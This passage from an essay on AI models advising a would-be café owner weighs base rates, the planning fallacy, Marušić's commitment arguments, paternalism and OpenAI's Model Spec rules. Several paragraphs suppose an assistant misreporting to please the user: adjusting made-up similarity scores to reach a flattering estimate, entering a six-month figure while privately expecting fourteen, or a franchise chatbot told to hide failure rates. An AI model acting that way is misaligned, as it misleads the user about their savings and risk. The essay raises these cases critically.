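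Kokotajlo accepted the use of reference classes and thought every method on his list had its place. He worried that the good reputation of one method had led people to trust the others. "Things take longer than people expect, so I'll double it" may be a decent rule for the café, but it isn't based on data about cafés. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead. An assistant could easily do this by saying "about half of small counter-service restaurants in one American study closed within three years", or, when it has no such figure, "my guess is that this will take longer than you think".

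### Starting from the details has its own problem

People disagree when they judge a plan on its merits, just as they do when they choose a reference class for it. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, had experts score about 300 AI-generated product ideas using a shared scoring guide. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. For ideas in language technology, agreement was 0.48 on market size but −0.23, worse than chance, on whether customers needed the product. AI models given only the scoring guide agreed with the experts at close to chance level on many questions.

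The experts agreed more closely on which ideas belonged in the better half, so details may be enough to tell strong plans from weak ones even when they can't support a precise score. The ideas were for business products based on patents, and a café may be easier to judge. Still, the experts saw the same ideas and evidently gave weight to different details. Choosing which details matter is much like choosing a reference class, but the choice is harder to see.

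Details seem to help more when an evaluator asks the same questions about every plan. Qu (2026), in *From Ideas to Actions*, built a system that summarizes a startup proposal under fixed headings, checks the size of its market and its defences against competitors, and combines the two results by a fixed rule. The system scored 0.63 on 396 past companies, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes false predictions of success more than missed ones. A language model without the structure scored 0.27. Qu's system scored 0.54 on the 198 companies not used to tune it.

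The descriptions sometimes drew on the companies' current websites, so they may have contained hints about how the companies turned out. Success also meant reaching a milestone such as a stock market listing or a late funding round, which few café owners aim for. The measure also grades verdicts, so it can't show whether the system would give calibrated probabilities. But the comparison is evidence against simply telling an assistant to judge the plan in front of it. The version that did better applied one rule to every proposal, and its tests against past companies make it partly an outside-view method.

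### Do the replies save the default?

The simplest way for defenders of base rates to answer the reference class problem is to use several classes, so they don't have to find the one correct class. If the classes give similar rates, as they do for first-year survival, the choice hardly matters. If they don't, the assistant can give a range and explain why the high and low figures differ: "Somewhere between half and two thirds of places like this last three years, and the lower figure is for small independents like yours."

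Another is to weight past cases by how similar they are to the plan, an approach associated with Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012). Dan Lovallo also discusses using a set of reference cases to build an outside view quickly in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, a podcast for executives. The calculation is a weighted average:

estimate = sum of (similarity × result) ÷ sum of similarities

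Suppose an assistant finds four past businesses, again invented. A café with a first-time owner took 20 months to break even, a café that changed hands took 7, a full restaurant took 26 and a station kiosk took 5. The plain average is 14.5 months. If the assistant weights them by similarity scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, in that order, the estimate is 17.5 months. When the owner then mentions taking over a place with regulars, the assistant swaps the first two scores, and the estimate falls to about 13 months.

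This handles the regulars much better than a flat average does. But the entire change came from two similarity scores that the assistant made up, so an assistant that wanted to please the owner could reach almost any figure between 5 and 26 months by adjusting them. One precaution is to score the cases before looking at their results. Another copy of the model could do the scoring with the results hidden, much as Christian and Mazor's models consulted copies that didn't know which side was the user's. It is unclear whether this would work for business plans.

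The remaining reply is that the assistant may depart from the base rate if it states which detail justifies doing so. The detail should be one that a café owner, for example, can check and a sceptic can dispute, such as "You're taking over 200 regulars, and most new cafés start with none," rather than an impression like "You seem really committed."

Critics are right that all of these replies bring back case-by-case judgement. The default then requires only that the assistant choose its comparison cases before it sees which answer they give, and explain each departure from them. This requirement is useful when there are many similar cases, and the corrective formula from the previous section depends on it. When there are few, the default becomes a formality, because the assistant is in effect inventing the comparison class as it goes.

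The café's six-month target is closer to the second situation. The official figures count closures, not cafés that break even, so the owner can't use any of the rates in the table to judge the target. The plan's own numbers are more useful. If rent, wages and other fixed costs come to $12,000 a month, and the café makes $4 on an average customer after ingredients, it needs 3,000 customers a month, or about 100 a day, to break even. The owner can stand outside the premises and count how many people walk past. A base rate then becomes useful again for the much narrower question of what share of passers-by usually stop for coffee.

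## The case that a plan is a commitment, not a prediction

Some philosophers argue that people deciding what to do should not treat their own future effort as a fact to forecast. A café owner can count passersby, but it makes less sense for the owner to estimate how many mornings they will get up at five to bake, because that is up to them. On this view, an assistant that responds to "I'm opening a café" by citing the share of owners who give up wrongly treats a decision as a prediction.

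### Deciding to quit smoking

Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, describes someone who decides to quit smoking. They throw away their cigarettes, tell their family and move a dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. They have also read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as 8 to 10, before they quit for good, and they have no reason to think they are different. Their doctor should conclude that they may well smoke again. Marušić thinks the smoker should not believe the same, because someone who says "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail" hasn't seriously decided.

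He developed this view at book length in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether I do this is up to me.
2. When something is up to me, I can settle whether I will do it by deciding, and I should decide on the reasons for doing it rather than on a forecast of my behaviour.
3. I have good enough reasons to do it, even allowing for how hard it will be.
4. A serious decision to do it includes believing that I will.
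5. So I may believe that I will do it, even though the evidence suggests a real chance that I won't.

The argument depends heavily on what "up to me" means. Marušić counts something as up to a person if they would fail at it only by ceasing to try. On his account, quitting smoking is up to the smoker, since the only way to fail is to light another cigarette. Getting into Yale Law School isn't up to the applicant, who can do everything right and still lose to stronger candidates.

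In *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Marušić describes a runner with an 80% chance of winning a marathon place by lottery and an 80% chance of running if they get one. A bookmaker would multiply the two and put the runner's chance of taking part at 64%. Marušić says the runner should treat the two figures differently. The runner can't decide to win the lottery, so the plan has to be "I'll run if I get a place." But it would be odd to add "and if I run", because running is what the runner is deciding to do.

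But the runner shouldn't ignore the second 80%. Marušić says it would be stupid to make decisions without any information about the chances of success. He wants the runner to take the figure as a sign of difficulty, and so as a reason to train hard or to ask whether the race is worth the trouble.

This distinction is smaller than it looks. In the 2012 paper, Marušić defines a difficult action as one the person is likely to fail at. The doctor and the smoker therefore learn the same thing from the relapse figure and differ only in how they use it. His argument doesn't require hiding the figure from the smoker.

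### The climber's leap

The American philosopher William James had earlier defended a similar idea. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, an essay he reprinted in *The Will to Believe and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897), he imagines being stuck in the Alps where the only way out is a terrible leap. He has never made such a jump, so he has no evidence that he can. If he feels confident, his confidence steadies his feet and he gets across. If he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. Either belief helps to make itself true, so he is more likely to survive if he believes he can make the jump.

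The climber has to jump, but the café owner can keep the job. The climber's confidence also directly affects the jump. An owner's confidence might help in a meeting with the landlord, but it won't bring more people down the street, whatever experiments show about optimism in general. A closer comparison might be a climber still in the valley choosing a route, when it would be useful to know how many people get stuck on that face of the mountain.

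### Is this just wishful thinking?

Marušić accepts that his argument permits some wishful thinking, which he calls "licensed", a word he borrows from the philosopher David Velleman. But he permits it only when the matter is up to the person and they have good reasons for the action beyond wanting it. This is his answer to the obvious objection that the argument lets people believe whatever they would like to be true. He therefore agrees with James about truths that depend on our own actions, but not about religious faith, since whether God exists isn't up to us. For the same reason, a person can't simply decide that 100 people a day will want coffee.

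Even within these limits, the view has strange results. In the Bible, Christ tells Saint Peter that Peter will deny him three times. Marušić holds that Peter is right not to believe this, because keeping faith is up to him. He concedes that some readers will think this example refutes his view.

One problem is that a person who never regards a lapse as likely has less reason to guard against it. A friend who believed the prediction could have told Peter to go home for the night. Marušić can reply that difficulty is reason enough to take precautions. That is probably true of minor precautions, but expensive ones are harder to justify without a probability. An owner deciding whether to spend $1,500 a month on a part-time manager, as a precaution against burning out, needs some idea of how likely burnout is.

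Rioux, in *Hope*, rejects the fourth premise instead. Her example is Betsy, who has a poor record with exercise but decides to run a marathon. Betsy believes neither that she will run it nor that she will fail. She hopes to run it, and this hope leads her to try different training plans, find a running partner and hire an expensive coach. Marušić's argument implies that Betsy isn't serious, which is hard to accept given that she has hired a coach.

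If Rioux is right, the café owner can be fully committed without believing they will meet the six-month target. The owner only has to believe that success is possible, which is consistent with an assistant's estimate of a 30% chance.

### A higher bar for bad news

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, doubt that Marušić's first premise applies to many projects that call for perseverance. They describe a strong student who has a funded place on a PhD programme with a substantial dropout rate. She has never tried anything as demanding, so she can't know whether continued effort will be enough, and she may find out only after several years.

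They argue more narrowly that someone who has committed to a goal may reasonably demand stronger evidence before concluding that they will fail. A student still choosing between English, physics and political science could drop English after one disastrous paper. Once she has chosen physics, one bad exam shouldn't be enough to make her give it up.

Morton and Paul argue that persisting can be reasonable, not just stubborn, because evidence about distant goals is often inconclusive and careful people can disagree about when it is strong enough to justify a conclusion. Accuracy comes first, but several standards for how much evidence is enough may be equally defensible. A person may then use the one that protects them from giving up too soon, because someone who quits whenever another option looks more promising will rarely finish a long project.

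The student still has to take the bad exam seriously by changing how she studies and tracking further results. If they stay bad, she should sharply lower her estimate of her chances. Suppose the café owner planned for 100 customers a day and averages 60 in the first month. An outsider might decide the café is failing. The owner could reasonably wait another month while trying longer opening hours, but waiting would be harder to justify after six months at 60.

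The higher bar applies only to evidence that arrives after the commitment. Morton and Paul give the example of an adult who resolves to become a world-class runner after many attempts to run a mile in under ten minutes, all of which failed. The resolution doesn't make those failures weaker evidence.

This apparently makes the weight of a base rate depend on when someone learns it. Suppose two café owners sign identical leases. One learned before signing that 30% of similar cafés break even within six months, and the other learns it a week after. The first must give the figure full weight, while the second could apparently treat it as new evidence that has to meet a higher standard. That seems odd, because the figure describes the same cafés in both cases. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022), a reply to Morton and Paul, raises a related problem about how their account combines reasoning before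 a commitment with reasoning after it.

They could answer that a well-sourced base rate is strong enough to meet the higher standard anyway. Even so, the puzzle is a reason for an assistant to mention the base rate before the owner signs anything, when the higher standard doesn't yet apply and the owner can still easily choose another plan.

Morton and Paul also limit their claim to people who could recover from failure. A low-income student who stays in a class and fails it could lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may be better off staying highly sensitive to warning signs. The same goes for a business owner who is spending retirement savings. An owner with other money and a job to return to can wait longer before concluding from a slow month that the business will fail.

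### What an advisor may doubt

An assistant advising a bakery owner won't be carrying out the plan itself. Morton and Paul say that an uninvolved observer doesn't need protection from despair, and so has no reason of this kind to require more evidence before concluding that a plan will fail. Marušić likewise expects the smoker's doctor to go by the evidence. Neither account gives an assistant grounds to adopt the owner's optimism in its own forecast.

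How the advisor should talk to the owner is a separate question. In the essay "Freedom and Resentment", the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two ways of relating to people. We usually deal with others as participants, whom we can argue with, trust or resent, but we can also view a person as an object of policy, something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Marušić applies this contrast to belief. He says that when someone makes us a promise, we normally decide whether to trust them, rather than treating the promise as one more piece of evidence about their behaviour.

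But the café owner hasn't promised the assistant anything. In *Believing in Others*, Paul and Morton consider what we owe friends, relatives and students who have set themselves a hard goal without promising us that they will reach it. They distinguish doubting that a person is committed from doubting that the person will succeed. Doubting a friend's commitment can wrong them, because it treats what they say about their own aims as a symptom to diagnose. Paul and Morton would generally give a friend the benefit of the doubt on this, even after several abandoned diets. But they think expecting a committed friend to fail doesn't wrong the friend, since success also depends on ability and opportunity, which only evidence can settle.

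An assistant isn't a friend in their sense, and they see little wrong with privately doubting a neighbour's New Year's resolution. Still, the distinction helps an assistant choose what to say. If it tells a café owner "Most people who say this lose interest within a year", it questions the owner's seriousness on no particular evidence. It can avoid that by saying "Most small cafés take longer than this to find enough customers, even when the owner works every hour".

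Strawson's contrast also counts against protecting the owner's morale by staying quiet. If an assistant estimates 14 months but enters 6 in the spreadsheet and doesn't mention its estimate because the owner seems excited, it is managing the owner. Paul and Morton allow friends to put a positive spin on the evidence when the person has a real chance, but not to withhold the evidence.

They suggest that people with hard goals may do best with two kinds of ally, some who share their optimism and some who watch for warning signs. An owner whose friends all love the idea of a café already has plenty of the first kind, but one whose whole family thinks it is madness may get more from an advisor who takes the plan seriously enough to improve it.

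### Dividing up the café

Marušić's test works better on the parts of a plan than on the whole. For each part of the café plan, an assistant can ask whether the owner could keep trying and still fail.

| Part of the plan | Could the owner fail while still trying? | What the record of other cafés is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Opening six days a week for a year | Rarely, apart from illness | Showing how tiring it is and what help to arrange |
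| Closing the café if losses reach $20,000 | No | Showing how hard it is to stop at a limit |
| Finishing the building work by spring | Yes | Forecasting the delay |
| Serving 100 customers a day | Yes | Forecasting demand |
| Breaking even within six months | Yes | Forecasting the date |

The six-month target fails the test because it depends on customers and builders. The planning fallacy mostly concerns targets like this. Kahneman's curriculum committee chose to keep working until its textbook was finished, but the amount of work required wasn't up to the committee, and its estimate was about six years too short.

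The base rate for a café's success reflects effort as well as luck and demand, so an owner might fairly object that it includes people who gave up. In the invented class of 100 cafés, 30 broke even within six months. Suppose the owners of those 30 all kept up their planned effort. Of the other 70 owners, 20 cut their hours or quit, and 50 did everything they had planned but still missed the target. Of the 80 who kept going, 30 succeeded, or about 38%.

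Even 38% may be too high for a determined newcomer. Some of the 20 probably gave up because customers weren't coming, and would have missed the target anyway. If that is true of all 20, the figure goes back to 30%. In this example, the owner's commitment adds at most about 8 percentage points, although it could matter much more for a plan like quitting smoking.

An assistant can therefore assume the owner will follow the plan and forecast the result. It might say, "If you keep to the hours and budget in this plan, I'd put your chance of breaking even by month six at about one in three." The assistant accepts the owner's word on hours and budget, which the owner controls, but still relies on evidence to estimate demand for coffee.

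The owner may still want to work towards six months. Marušić describes a host who thinks a friend probably won't make it to dinner but sets a place for her anyway. The host can plan as if the friend were coming, but couldn't sincerely promise a son who adores her that she will be there. The owner can likewise use six months as a target when deciding how hard to push in the spring. But an owner who puts six months in a business plan for the bank is telling the bank that the customers will come.

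It is also a poor guide to how much cash to keep. Morton and Paul warn against acting on a hopeful assumption one doesn't believe when a mistake would have serious consequences, and compare it to treating a ladder as sound while believing it isn't. The owner in the earlier example has $20,000 left after opening, enough for six months of losses. If the owner thinks 14 months is more likely, signing the lease with only that much in reserve is the kind of risk they warn against.

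## The case for letting the user choose whether to hear a forecast

A café owner who signs a lease with too little cash in reserve is mostly risking their own money. Some people think that adults who are free to risk their savings on a café should also be free to decide how much they want to know about the odds. On this view, the assistant should write the business plan the user asked for, and forecast how the café will do only if the user wants it to. The argument would apply equally to someone buying lottery tickets, because it doesn't depend on how much control the person has over the outcome.

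### Can a fact be paternalistic?

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone against their will on the grounds that this will benefit them or protect them from harm. A bank would be acting paternalistically if it withheld the owner's $60,000 for their own good. So would an assistant that refused to write the plan until the owner agreed to keep their job for another year.

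Quoting a failure rate leaves the owner free to open the café and gives them more information. Many philosophers treat offering reasons as the respectful alternative to interference, but Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argued that it can also be paternalistic. In Tsai's account, this happens when someone offers reasons because they distrust another person's ability to think or choose well, doing so conveys that distrust, and it intrudes on a matter that belongs to the other person.

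Suppose the owner asks for help with the business plan and the assistant starts with "Before we begin, you should know that most new cafés miss their targets." The assistant knows almost nothing about this owner, so it can hardly distrust them in particular. But the company that trained it may have made this warning the default because it believes hopeful planners seldom check how similar plans turned out, which is a low opinion of users in general, even if the evidence supports it.

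Whether the warning conveys distrust depends mostly on the wording. "You should know" suggests that the owner doesn't already know, while a note beside the break-even figure, giving the average for similar cafés and its source, conveys much less distrust. Repetition can convey distrust too, because an owner who hears the failure rate each time they get help with the logo, the menu and the lease could fairly conclude that the assistant thinks they haven't taken it in.

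How intrusive an unrequested comment is depends on the task. An owner who asks for a logo hasn't invited comment on whether to leave a steady job, which is the owner's decision. But when the owner asks the assistant to write a plan that includes a break-even month, that month becomes partly the assistant's concern. Tsai's conditions therefore count heavily against unrequested career advice, but only lightly against a remark about a number in the assistant's own spreadsheet.

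*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, accepts that persuasion can be disrespectful but holds that such persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. This view is easier to apply when an owner says, "I know the odds, please just write it." Repeating the odds would then be wrong, however tactfully the assistant did it. The view is less helpful for choosing a default, which covers users who haven't said what they want.

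Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemic paternalism, which means interfering in someone's inquiry to improve what they believe. The café owner may not be inquiring into anything, because they have already settled on six months and now want a document. An assistant that brings up the average reopens a question the owner had closed or raises one they never asked.

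Offering reasons is arguably also a form of respect. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) starts from the premise that trying to persuade people is an essential way of recognizing them as rational. Although Galley is writing about moral questions, not matters like a break-even date, an assistant that gives the owner a figure and lets them decide how much weight to give it also treats them as capable of making that judgment.

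### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Several rules in its October 2025 version are relevant to the café case.

OpenAI forbids its models to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own, including by concealing relevant facts or emphasizing them selectively. A model therefore may not hide the odds to get more cafés opened, or dwell on them to discourage risk. A separate honesty rule says that, by default, a model should not mislead by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Learning that the average is 18 months would materially change the understanding of an owner who thinks six months is typical, but not of one who has already seen the figure.

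To avoid sycophancy, OpenAI wants its models to give the same facts however the user phrases the question. It wants a model that critiques someone's work to act as a "firm sounding board", though the café owner hasn't asked for a critique. OpenAI also wants its models to be hopeful without sugar-coating. In one example, a user admits to being bad at drawing faces, and OpenAI rejects the reply "I bet you're better than you think" in favor of one that suggests exercises.

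The user makes the final decision. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the model should say so briefly, then respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. OpenAI adds that the model should never aim to persuade.

In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic names honesty and preserving the user's autonomy as parts of good guidance. But it measured only sycophancy and left the other two, which it described as more nuanced, for future research. Its 9% figure therefore doesn't measure how often Claude left out a fact the user needed or pressed one on a user who didn't want it. Anthropic also compares Claude to a brilliant friend who speaks frankly and gives information based on evidence. A friend who knew the accounts of a hundred cafés would probably mention them, but wouldn't repeat them a week later.

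### Where the rules leave the default open

Two of OpenAI's examples call for opposite responses. In one, a user who is fed up with their job asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. OpenAI wants the model to pause before drafting it, because the user earlier said they were saving for a home and wanted a stable income. In the other, a user says that law schools have accepted them. OpenAI wants the model to congratulate them, and marks "Law school is a lot of work, do you feel ready for it?" as a violation.

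The café owner resembles both users. They are excited and want a document that will help them leave a steady job. But neither example settles whether to quote a base rate. The resignation example depends on goals the user had already stated, and an assistant meeting the café owner for the first time wouldn't know the owner's goals. Its warning also concerns a likely consequence, a delayed down payment, rather than how often people who quit without another job regret it.

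In a closer example, a user asks the model to add type labels to a short program that may contain a bug. In an interactive chat, OpenAI wants the model to add the labels, leave the suspect line unchanged and point out the possible bug. By analogy, the assistant would keep the café owner's six-month figure in the spreadsheet and add a note that it looks short. But anyone can run the program to see whether it fails, and there is no such test for the owner's forecast, which may turn out to be right.

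OpenAI's advice on numbers complicates that note. Its models should express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, but should not put a percentage on their own uncertainty unless someone asks. They may use round numbers and ranges. An assistant could therefore volunteer "similar cafés take about a year and a half", but probably not "I'd give this a 30% chance". The first figure is about other people's cafés and the second takes this owner's plan into account, so the rule favours the less tailored figure.

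The rules also differ in how easily a user can override them. Only an explicit instruction can override the honesty rule, so an owner's obvious excitement doesn't give the assistant permission to mislead them. OpenAI calls the rule about long-term goals a guideline, which means context alone can override it. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), from April, explains that the company makes as many rules as possible guidelines to avoid being paternalistic. The assistant should therefore tell an excited owner the base rate for cafés if leaving it out would mislead them, but it has more room to stay quiet if the figure is merely useful.

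Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can override the honesty rule too. A company selling café franchises could instruct its chatbot not to bring up failure rates, and the company rather than the user would then be choosing whether the user hears a forecast. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, but the user might never learn of the instruction.

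According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the document clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. "Six months" could be an unsupported premise if the owner means it as a prediction, but there may be no premise to correct if it is a target.

### One default for everyone

A cautious bank manager discourages only the people who come to one branch, but an assistant's default reaches far more people. OpenAI reported hundreds of millions of users in April 2025. Human advisors also make different mistakes from one another, so someone who gets a gloomy answer from an accountant may get a better one from a former café owner. People who use the same assistant are more likely to get the same wrong answer.

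Even a small effect on users' decisions could keep many businesses from opening. The usage figures from Wadman and OpenAI imply that roughly 1.2 million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan a business they hadn't yet started. If a standard warning led one in 50 of them to give up (an invented rate), about 24,000 businesses would not open. Many might have failed, but some might have benefited people other than their owners. A founder deciding whether to risk their savings has little reason to count those benefits.

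In a 2001 model, the economists Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch described how overconfident entrepreneurs can benefit others. For example, several people might each have a hunch about whether a side street could support a café, and decide in turn after seeing what the others did. The first two are pessimistic and stay away. The third is optimistic, but two pessimistic hunches seem to outweigh one optimistic one, so the third stays away too. Everyone after that does the same, whatever their own hunch, and nobody finds out whether a café would have worked. An overconfident person who ignores the others and opens one there gives everyone useful information.

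Overconfident people also fail more often in the model, so a group does best with some of them but not too many. If a default toward base rates discouraged these people in particular, everyone else could miss out on learning from them.

This extension to AI assistants is a conjecture. It holds only if warnings change decisions, deter unusual ventures at least as much as ordinary bad ones, and prevent more benefit than loss. Bernardo and Welch built a theoretical model and did not test AI advice. The argument from scale also applies to encouragement, since an assistant that told everyone to go ahead could lead thousands of people to sign leases they can't afford.

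Even if the conjecture is right, it doesn't justify hiding the figure. An assistant that withheld it so that society would get more experiments would be risking the owner's savings for other people's benefit. That would be harder to defend than paternalism, which at least aims at the owner's good. It would also closely resemble the kind of agenda that OpenAI prohibits. The scale argument is a better reason for the assistant to avoid a discouraging tone and to pay attention to whatever is unusual about a plan.

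### Silence steers too

An assistant that lets the user choose whether to hear a forecast still needs a default for when the user hasn't chosen. If it enters the owner's six-month figure without comment, the owner will probably keep believing it. In *For Your Own Good*, Lichtenberg discusses the inevitability of nudging, or influencing people's choices without forbidding any of them. Silence by default is also a nudge, so its defenders can't object to volunteering the base rate merely because doing so influences the owner.

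Advocates of user choice can reply that the assistant should offer the forecast instead of giving it or withholding it. It could ask a café owner, "Would you like to know how long similar cafés have taken?" and let the owner decide. But if the assistant asks only when the record is discouraging, an owner who knows this will learn the bad news from the offer. To avoid that, the assistant would have to make the same offer for promising plans and poor ones.

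Users may tire of being asked every time whether they want a forecast. A permanent setting would avoid this, but someone might turn forecasts off while thinking of a novel they write at weekends. That choice would be a weak reason to withhold a forecast two years later, when they plan to open a $60,000 café.

### Asking for a figure one doesn't know exists

An owner who doesn't know that anyone has collected a base rate is unlikely to ask for it, and their silence doesn't mean they have chosen to go without it. This is the main reason why autonomy doesn't support giving the odds only on request.

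Asking users whether they want a forecast meets most of the objection, because they can know a forecast is available without hearing it. One of OpenAI's examples works roughly this way. A user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. In the preferred answer, the model says it can't predict her response and offers general insights into rebuilding trust if the user is open to them.

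People with a family history of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder, face a starker version of this choice when they decide whether to take a genetic test they know exists. Many people respect a decision not to take it, partly because the result wouldn't lead to a cure. The café owner, by contrast, could act on an 18-month average, for example by finding a cheaper site or waiting until they have saved more. They may still decline to hear it, but the assistant has more reason to make sure they know what they are declining.

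### Other people's money

The owner can waive a warning about their own losses, but other people may also lose money if the café fails. Half of the $60,000 might belong to a spouse. A bank might lend on the strength of the six-month forecast, and a barista might leave a secure job to work there. If the café didn't break even by its seventh month, it would run out of cash and the barista could be out of work.

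Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good, so warning the owner for the barista's sake isn't paternalistic. Tsai's objection to intrusion is also weaker here, since the matter is no longer the owner's alone. But this argument needs a limit, because nearly every business could harm someone besides its owner, and an assistant that warned whenever such harm was possible would almost never leave the choice to the user.

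What these people can find out for themselves also matters. A bank has seen many business plans and can refuse the loan or charge more for it. A spouse may have discussed the café for months, or may know nothing about it. The barista probably won't see the accounts and has the least chance to judge the risk.

Telling the owner the forecast doesn't guarantee that any third parties will hear it. The assistant has more direct responsibility for the document it writes, and OpenAI's honesty rule covers misleading third parties as well as users. If the owner doesn't want a forecast, the assistant can still label six months as the owner's target in the version for the bank. It shouldn't describe that figure as typical of similar cafés if it has evidence to the contrary.

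## How far project forecasts miss and whether base rates correct them

An assistant's forecast is useful to the café owner only if it is likely to be more accurate than the owner's own, whether or not the owner asked for it. For a base-rate forecast to be more accurate, owners' estimates have to miss in a predictable direction, and adjusting them using the record of similar projects has to bring them closer to what happens. Researchers have tested both conditions, though mostly on students' coursework, software and railways.

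### Thirty-seven theses

The best-known experiments on the planning fallacy come from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses, and asked each to predict as accurately as they could when they would hand it in. On average, the students predicted they would need 34 more days, but they took 55. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. The 55-day average excludes four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

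The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 49 days, and about half of the students took even longer than they had predicted.

Students who predicted a later date still tended to finish later, and the correlation between forecast and result was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. Telling every student "55 days", the class average, would have been right on average but would have discarded most of what they knew about their own theses. A better correction moves every forecast later and keeps their order. The theses took about 64% longer than forecast, so a student who said 20 days would get 33, and one who said 50 would get 82.

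In the next study, 104 students named things they meant to finish within a week, such as an essay or a bicycle repair. Schoolwork took 10.7 days against a forecast of 5.8, and other tasks took 9.2 against 5.0. On average, the students gave themselves a 74% chance of meeting their schoolwork forecasts, but they finished only 37% of that work in time. Showing off probably doesn't explain the gap, because the students who knew that the researchers would check their forecasts were just as optimistic as the others.

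Deadlines mattered more than forecasts. Of the 62 students whose schoolwork had a deadline, 81% met it, but only 39% finished by the time they had predicted. The closest thing a café has to a deadline is the month its money runs out, and missing that is more serious than losing a few marks.

### Remembering is not enough

Buehler and colleagues had another group of students say their thoughts aloud as they made these forecasts. About 71% of the thoughts were plans for doing the work, and 3% were about things that might go wrong. Another 7% were about their own past projects, nearly always ones that had gone well, and 1% were about other people's experience. Most students could recall a late project when the researchers asked for one, but they tended to blame something temporary, and did so more than when they explained why a friend had been late.

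The fourth study is the closest of the five to what an assistant might do. The researchers gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, due in one or two weeks, and asked when they would finish it. One group only made a forecast. A second group first described how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group did the same, then worked out what date that habit implied for this exercise and described a plausible way they might finish on that date.

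| | Forecast only | Recalled the past | Recalled it and applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average miss in either direction, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling the past on its own had almost no effect. The students said they usually finished about a day before the deadline, then predicted that this time they would finish much earlier. Only the third group lost the optimistic bias. So an assistant that mentions an 18-month average and then goes back to the spreadsheet may not change the owner's estimate. It might do better to ask what an 18-month wait would look like at this café, and what the owner would live on in month twelve.

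The last row of the table is less encouraging, because the third group's forecasts missed by as much as anyone else's, though they were now about as likely to be too late as too early. The students had become more cautious without learning anything about this exercise. That caution is still useful for many purposes. For example, an owner deciding how much cash to keep would much rather be three months too pessimistic than three months too optimistic.

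It isn't clear that considering the past made the third group more careful, either. They had also imagined events going more slowly, and that alone might have had this effect. Buehler and colleagues acknowledged that their design couldn't separate the two.

*Planning Fallacy*, a post by Yudkowsky, more bluntly advises planners to ask how long similar projects took, ignore whatever is special about this one, and accept the answer. In the computer exercise, this would have made the forecasts too late. Students with two weeks would have predicted day 12 or 13, based on their own account of their habits, but they finished on day 9 on average. They correctly expected to finish earlier than usual but overestimated how much earlier.

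An assistant is also an outsider, and outsiders in the fifth study were too pessimistic. These observers were other students who saw the exercise, the deadline and one person's own forecast, then predicted when that person would finish. Some also saw the person's plans, some the person's usual finishing times, and some both. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the person's past when explaining their forecasts, compared with 2% of the people doing the exercise. On average, the observers' predictions were 1.7 days too late, while those of the people doing the exercise were 1.3 days too early. Even observers who saw the plans but not the usual finishing times predicted too late a finish. Outside advisers seem to discount a hopeful plan without prompting, and also giving them a base rate can push their estimate too far.

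### When people don't underestimate

Later researchers have disagreed about how general the bias is. *Backward planning* lists studies that found underestimates in personal, academic and paid work. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* reports that research has almost universally found biased predictions of how long tasks take, but *Self-regulation of time* notes that researchers do not agree on the direction of the bias.

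*How We Predict Time Usage*, a chapter in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's 2018 book on time predictions, reports a systematic review of the research. Across all tasks and projects, the review found no general tendency to predict too little or too much time. On average, people in laboratories and professionals estimating small software jobs were unbiased. Underestimation appeared in larger work, with a median overrun of about 20% in software projects of at least 100 working hours.

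Size probably matters because a short laboratory task leaves little room for surprises, such as a supplier going bankrupt. Part of the disagreement may also come from what people are predicting. *Self-regulation of time* distinguishes how long a task takes from when someone finishes it. A student may know that an essay needs eight hours and still be wrong about the day they will finish, because they have other things to do that week. Opening a café takes far more than 100 hours, and a break-even forecast predicts a date, so on both counts the café belongs with the projects that run late.

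Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also point out that people are more likely to start projects they underestimate. Suppose five people consider opening identical cafés, each of which would take 12 months to break even. They guess 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months, so their average is exactly right. But if only those who expect to break even within ten months sign a lease, the two who do have an average guess of 7.5 months. This can happen even if neither has an optimistic temperament.

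This is a good argument for starting from base rates, and it doesn't depend on the psychology of planning. Someone who asks for a business plan has usually decided the café looks worth opening. An assistant therefore hears much more often from the people who guessed 6 and 9 than from those who guessed 15 and 18, and it should expect their estimates to be low even if people in general are good at estimating.

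Another explanation is that people consult their experience but misremember it. Roy (2014), in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, argues that people often predict too little time because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. Roy reports that correcting these memories is one of the few remedies that make forecasts more accurate as well as less biased. Software project forecasts also improve when forecasters have data on how long similar projects took.

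If Roy is right, an assistant that asks "How long did your last project take?" will get an answer that is too low. It would do better to ask for dated records, such as the first email to the builder and the final invoice. Friends who remember opening a café in "about a year" may also be underestimating how long it took.

### Reading an uplift off a curve

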